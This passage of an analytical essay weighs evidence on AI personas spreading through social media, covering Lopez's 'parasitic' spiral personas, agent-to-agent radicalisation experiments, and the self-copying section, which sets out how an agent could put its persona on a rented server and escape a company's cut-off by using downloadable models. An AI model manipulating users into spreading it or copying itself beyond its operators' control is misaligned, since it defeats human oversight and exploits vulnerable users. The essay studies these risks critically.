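Her evidence shows that such behaviour occurred, but not how common it was. She chose accounts that fitted the pattern and had no comparison group, so her list of risk factors, such as heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism, is tentative. She usually saw people's posts but not the private conversations that led to them. She links a decline in August 2025 to GPT-4o's removal, but OpenAI restored the model within days, so the removal alone can't easily explain a lasting decline.

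One reader objected that Lopez says too little about what the users believed. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a conscious being in trouble has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Lopez replied that a parasite's host can be willing, and that the chatbots had encouraged many users to feel specially chosen. The objection still matters for the aggregation argument because, if users' beliefs drive the spreading, correcting those beliefs could stop it without any change to the models. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict, which is a better way to test it than collecting more examples that fit.

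### The case against a growing total

People have limited time, so AI personas compete for it with each other as well as with human performers. Suppose AI personas get 5% of the time that people spend on social media. If the number of personas rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and their combined share stays at 5%, the average persona loses nine tenths of its audience time and the total doesn't change. The total grows only if people spend more time on AI personas and less on something else. The number of personas is therefore a poor measure of their combined influence.

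Operators also want different things. Vedal wants viewers for a comedy show, while Jessica Foster's operator wanted to sell sexual pictures. Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that an operator's detailed instructions might also outweigh a slight leaning in the model. The audiences are hard to combine too, since a persona's fans won't necessarily take its advice on how to vote.

Novelty also fades. The AI Village's second charity drive raised about a quarter as much as its first, and posting under #keep4o gradually declined after GPT-4o's retirement.

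An operator can switch off a single persona, and a company that withdraws a shared model can interrupt every persona that depends on it, at least until the operators find a replacement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite an unusually devoted audience.

### Shared leanings and influence between agents

Operators' different aims do not rule out a combined effect. In the coin-toss example, 10,000 personas could have 10,000 different purposes and still produce a large net push, because the purposes would tend to cancel out and leave the shared tilt. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems understand their own identity, argues that copies of one model can have more reliably aligned preferences than a group of people. Different models may share habits too. Truth Terminal's version of Llama, for example, learned from conversations with Claude Opus. But nobody has yet measured a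 common tilt across public personas, so the combined effect is only a possibility.

Personas can also draw attention to each other, as Truth Terminal and the AI account Fi did. But when a popular persona recommends an obscure one, the new followers come from the popular one's existing audience, so cross-promotion adds more to follower counts than to the number of people reached.

Agents may influence other agents without taking up human attention. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a small Llama model try to make another copy's beliefs more extreme. The target played one of 3,309 characters based on real survey respondents. Every five turns of a 30-turn conversation, the researchers asked it how important the belief was, how much money and time it would give to the cause, and whether it would accept violence.

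The targets' answers became more extreme than they did in neutral conversations about the same belief. This happened even with beliefs the target had called unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The effect was stronger when the influencer reinforced a belief that already mattered to the target, and it spread to related beliefs.

The experiment shows that a determined agent can change what another says, but the researchers had told the influencer to do this. They also used an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and stronger models may respond differently. The total influence depends heavily on whether targets go on to influence others, which the researchers didn't test. If each agent that adopts a belief passes it to 0.8 others on average, one agent leads to a total of five, including itself (1/(1 − 0.8)). If each passes it to 1.2 others, the total keeps growing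 until something stops it, such as a shortage of agents that don't already hold the belief. The same calculation applies to Lopez's seeds, but nobody has published an estimate of the average number of others reached by each agent or seed.

### Personas that copy themselves

A persona can outlast its model if people or software copy its description. Some ChatGPT users built their own versions of GPT-4o before its retirement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). An agent like those on Moltbook could in principle copy its own persona by putting its personality and memory files on a rented server, installing the free agent software and paying for access to a model. It would not need to steal the model. Truth Terminal, Neuro-sama and Kai Gritun are not known to have done this.

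An AI company that spotted such an agent could cut off its access to the company's models, but this would be less effective if the agent could use a model that anyone can download. Each copy would also have to win its own followers, mostly from people who already liked the original, so copying would add personas far more easily than it would enlarge their combined audience.

Copying could still give personas a leaning that the original model lacked. *The Artificial Self* points out that, over time, the patterns we see will mostly be those that are good at persisting and spreading, whether or not anyone designed them that way. Suppose two versions of a persona start out equally common, but one holds steady while the other grows by 10% a month because its users share it more. After two years, the growing version is almost ten times as common (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8). The surviving personas would then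 tend to be good at getting people to spread them.

People also influence which versions survive. AI companies now usually adjust their public models to stop the Sydney character from appearing, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Lopez found that Reddit communities for human users quickly shut down the spiral personas' posts. Users often set up separate forums for this reason, where the posts could continue but would reach fewer people who didn't already believe in the personas.
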